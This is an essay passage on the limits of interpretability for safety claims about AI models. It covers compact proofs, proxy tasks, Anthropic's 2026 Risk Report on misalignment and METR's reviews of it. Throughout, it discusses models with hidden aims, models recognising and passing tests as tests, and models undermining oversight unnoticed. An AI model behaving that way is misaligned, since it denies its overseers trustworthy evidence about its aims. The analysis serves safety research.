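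Repeated checks don't necessarily solve this. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, told Wiblin in a 2025 podcast interview that he no longer expected to reverse-engineer models fully. According to the episode's summary, detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should still help if other techniques fill the gaps. Suppose a tool has features for 90% of concepts and detects each of those 90% of the time. After ten independent checks, it will almost certainly have detected any concept it has a feature for, but it will have missed the other 10% every time, and those might include a hidden aim.

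### "It cannot do this on any input"

A language model has too many possible inputs for test results to support a claim about all of them. This is the strongest argument for reverse-engineering networks in detail, because a mechanism can explain what happens on inputs nobody has tried.

We can see how this works in the small network that compares two pairs. Its output, before the final ReLU, is

ReLU(*p* − *q*) + ReLU(*q* − *p*) − 0.99*p* − 0.99*q*

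Suppose we know only that *p* and *q* are between 0 and 1, and want to prove that the output never exceeds 0.1. If we take the largest possible value of each term separately, we get 1 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 2, which is useless. But the first two terms together are the distance between *p* and *q*, and this distance can't be greater than *p* + *q*. The output is therefore at most

(*p* + *q*) − 0.99(*p* + *q*) = 0.01(*p* + *q*)

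which is no more than 0.02. The true maximum is 0.01. Understanding what two neurons do together made the guarantee a hundred times tighter, and it covers infinitely many values in one line.

Researchers call a guarantee obtained this way a *compact proof*. Its tightness also measures understanding, since missing part of the mechanism loosens the bound. This happened to Yip and colleagues, whose bound for one layer was much looser than the actual error, even though their network only did modular addition. In a language model, small gaps like this would accumulate from layer to layer.

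A proof also needs an exact statement of what the system must not do. "The output never exceeds 0.1" is exact, but nobody can write a formula for "gives no help to a criminal". The proof applies only to the weights and arithmetic it describes, so a quantised copy of the model would need a new proof.

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that detailed explanations could ever support a safety claim. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave most of that out. The omissions would include the rare, awkward cases that no simple rule covers, which are often where the risks are. But I expect the objection also applies to their own approach, because a single direction for honesty leaves out even more of the rare cases than a circuit does.

 

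*The limited upside of interpretability* goes further and argues that there may be no shortcut for predicting a complex system in detail. An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every day in between, but ecologists usually can't do the same for a forest. The essay argues that advanced AI will probably be more like the forest. The most efficient way to find out what such a system will do in a situation would then be to run it there. Only coarse models would reliably predict its behavior in new conditions, and those predictions would be limited in scope.

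A commenter accepts most of this but points out that safety may need only coarse predictions. Nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a chess program, without running it, but someone who knew that it searches through possible moves and gives high values to winning positions could predict that it will win. Details of a mechanism can therefore support a coarse prediction, though this is still weaker than a claim about every input, since AlphaZero might lose from some position that nobody has examined.

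Sometimes a claim about every input doesn't require an explanation of the model. A model with no internet connection can't attack a website, whatever it computes. The essay recommends simple plans like this, which limit the actions a system can take. These plans depend on assumptions about the surrounding machinery, which can also be wrong. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

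### Does it matter which level an explanation reaches?

DeepMind's team would judge an explanation at any level by whether it helps with a concrete task. The researchers had aimed for complete reverse-engineering and were disappointed with the progress, including their own. They now choose a *proxy task*, which can be measured on today's models and stands in for a problem they expect with future ones, and try the simplest methods first.

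Their work on sparse autoencoders persuaded them. For much of 2024 they measured how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activations from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what error would be low enough, or what a lower error meant for safety. They learned more from testing the features on tasks. They had predicted that classifiers built on these features would work better on new kinds of data, and this turned out to be mostly false. The best method for stopping Sonnet 4.5 from recognizing that it was being tested used a direction calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts, which required very little understanding of the model.

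Researchers can also use a task to test their understanding directly. If they think they know why a model behaves deceptively, they can predict the smallest prompt change that will stop it, then try that change. The team wants to judge ambitious reverse-engineering by results like this too.

Critics have raised two objections to the proposal. One comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody can foresee the uses of the most important discoveries, just as Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world before inventing them. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the change of direction but warns that the harder researchers work on a proxy task, the further it may drift from the real goal. DeepMind's own team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now". Such a detector would do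 perfectly on some tests but miss any lie that the model had not announced.

The second criticism is more serious for safety claims. Success on a proxy task is direct evidence that a method works on that task, but to conclude that it will work on a future model, we need a reason to think the two cases are alike in the relevant way. For the lie detector, we would have to explain what it responds to and whether other lies involve the same thing. That explanation can be short, but it has to describe a mechanism. Researchers can use a method's usefulness to decide whether to develop it further, but they still need this reasoning to support a claim about an untested case.

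The reverse-engineering programme has not yet supplied many such arguments either. Williams and colleagues note that people often call the field "pre-paradigmatic", and they cite *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) on the field's many unsolved basic problems.

### What a favourable verdict rested on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes one of the most explicit arguments so far that a developer's models are safe enough. It covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model, and concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, up from "very low" in the previous report.

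*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes how Anthropic divides misalignment into kinds, based on whether people already know about it and whether it affects the model's behaviour in general or only in certain contexts. The risk from each kind is the product of its probability, the harm it would do, and the probability that nobody would stop the harm in time.

For severe misalignment that is unknown and affects behaviour in general, the report relies mainly on the first factor, which it calls very unlikely. It gives four reasons:

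- Earlier Anthropic models, which learned in similar ways, did not show it.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were not subtle.
- The training that produced these particular models was unlikely to cause it.
- An assessment of the models themselves did not find it.

The first two reasons concern other models and the third concerns the learning process. These three can make a hidden aim less probable, but similar training does not guarantee similar results. Text classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, for example, generalised differently. The fourth reason concerns the models in question, but it holds only if they did not pass the assessment by recognising it as a test. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument.

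Much of the reasoning about the models' aims also depends on an earlier claim about their abilities, that they are unlikely to be able to undermine the company's oversight without anyone noticing. The fact that nobody has seen severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none if that claim is true, but much weaker evidence if it is false.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar conclusion in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version also led them to think that Anthropic's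 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was relatively lightweight and used only the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

This verdict is consistent with knowing little about a model's aims, because a product can be small when only one of its factors is small. Suppose the probability of a serious hidden aim is anywhere up to 30%, and the probability that a model with such an aim could cause a catastrophe is 1%. The risk is then at most 0.3%. If a more capable model raises the 1% to 50%, the limit rises to 15%, even though the evidence about aims has not changed.

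METR had relied on models' limited capabilities before, in its October 2025 *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR warned that misaligned reasoning could have gone unnoticed in the evaluations, but still thought dangerous misalignment unlikely, given what earlier models had been like and how limited these ones were. Limited capabilities will provide less support as models improve, and developers will need either safeguards that work whatever a model's aims are or much better evidence about those aims.
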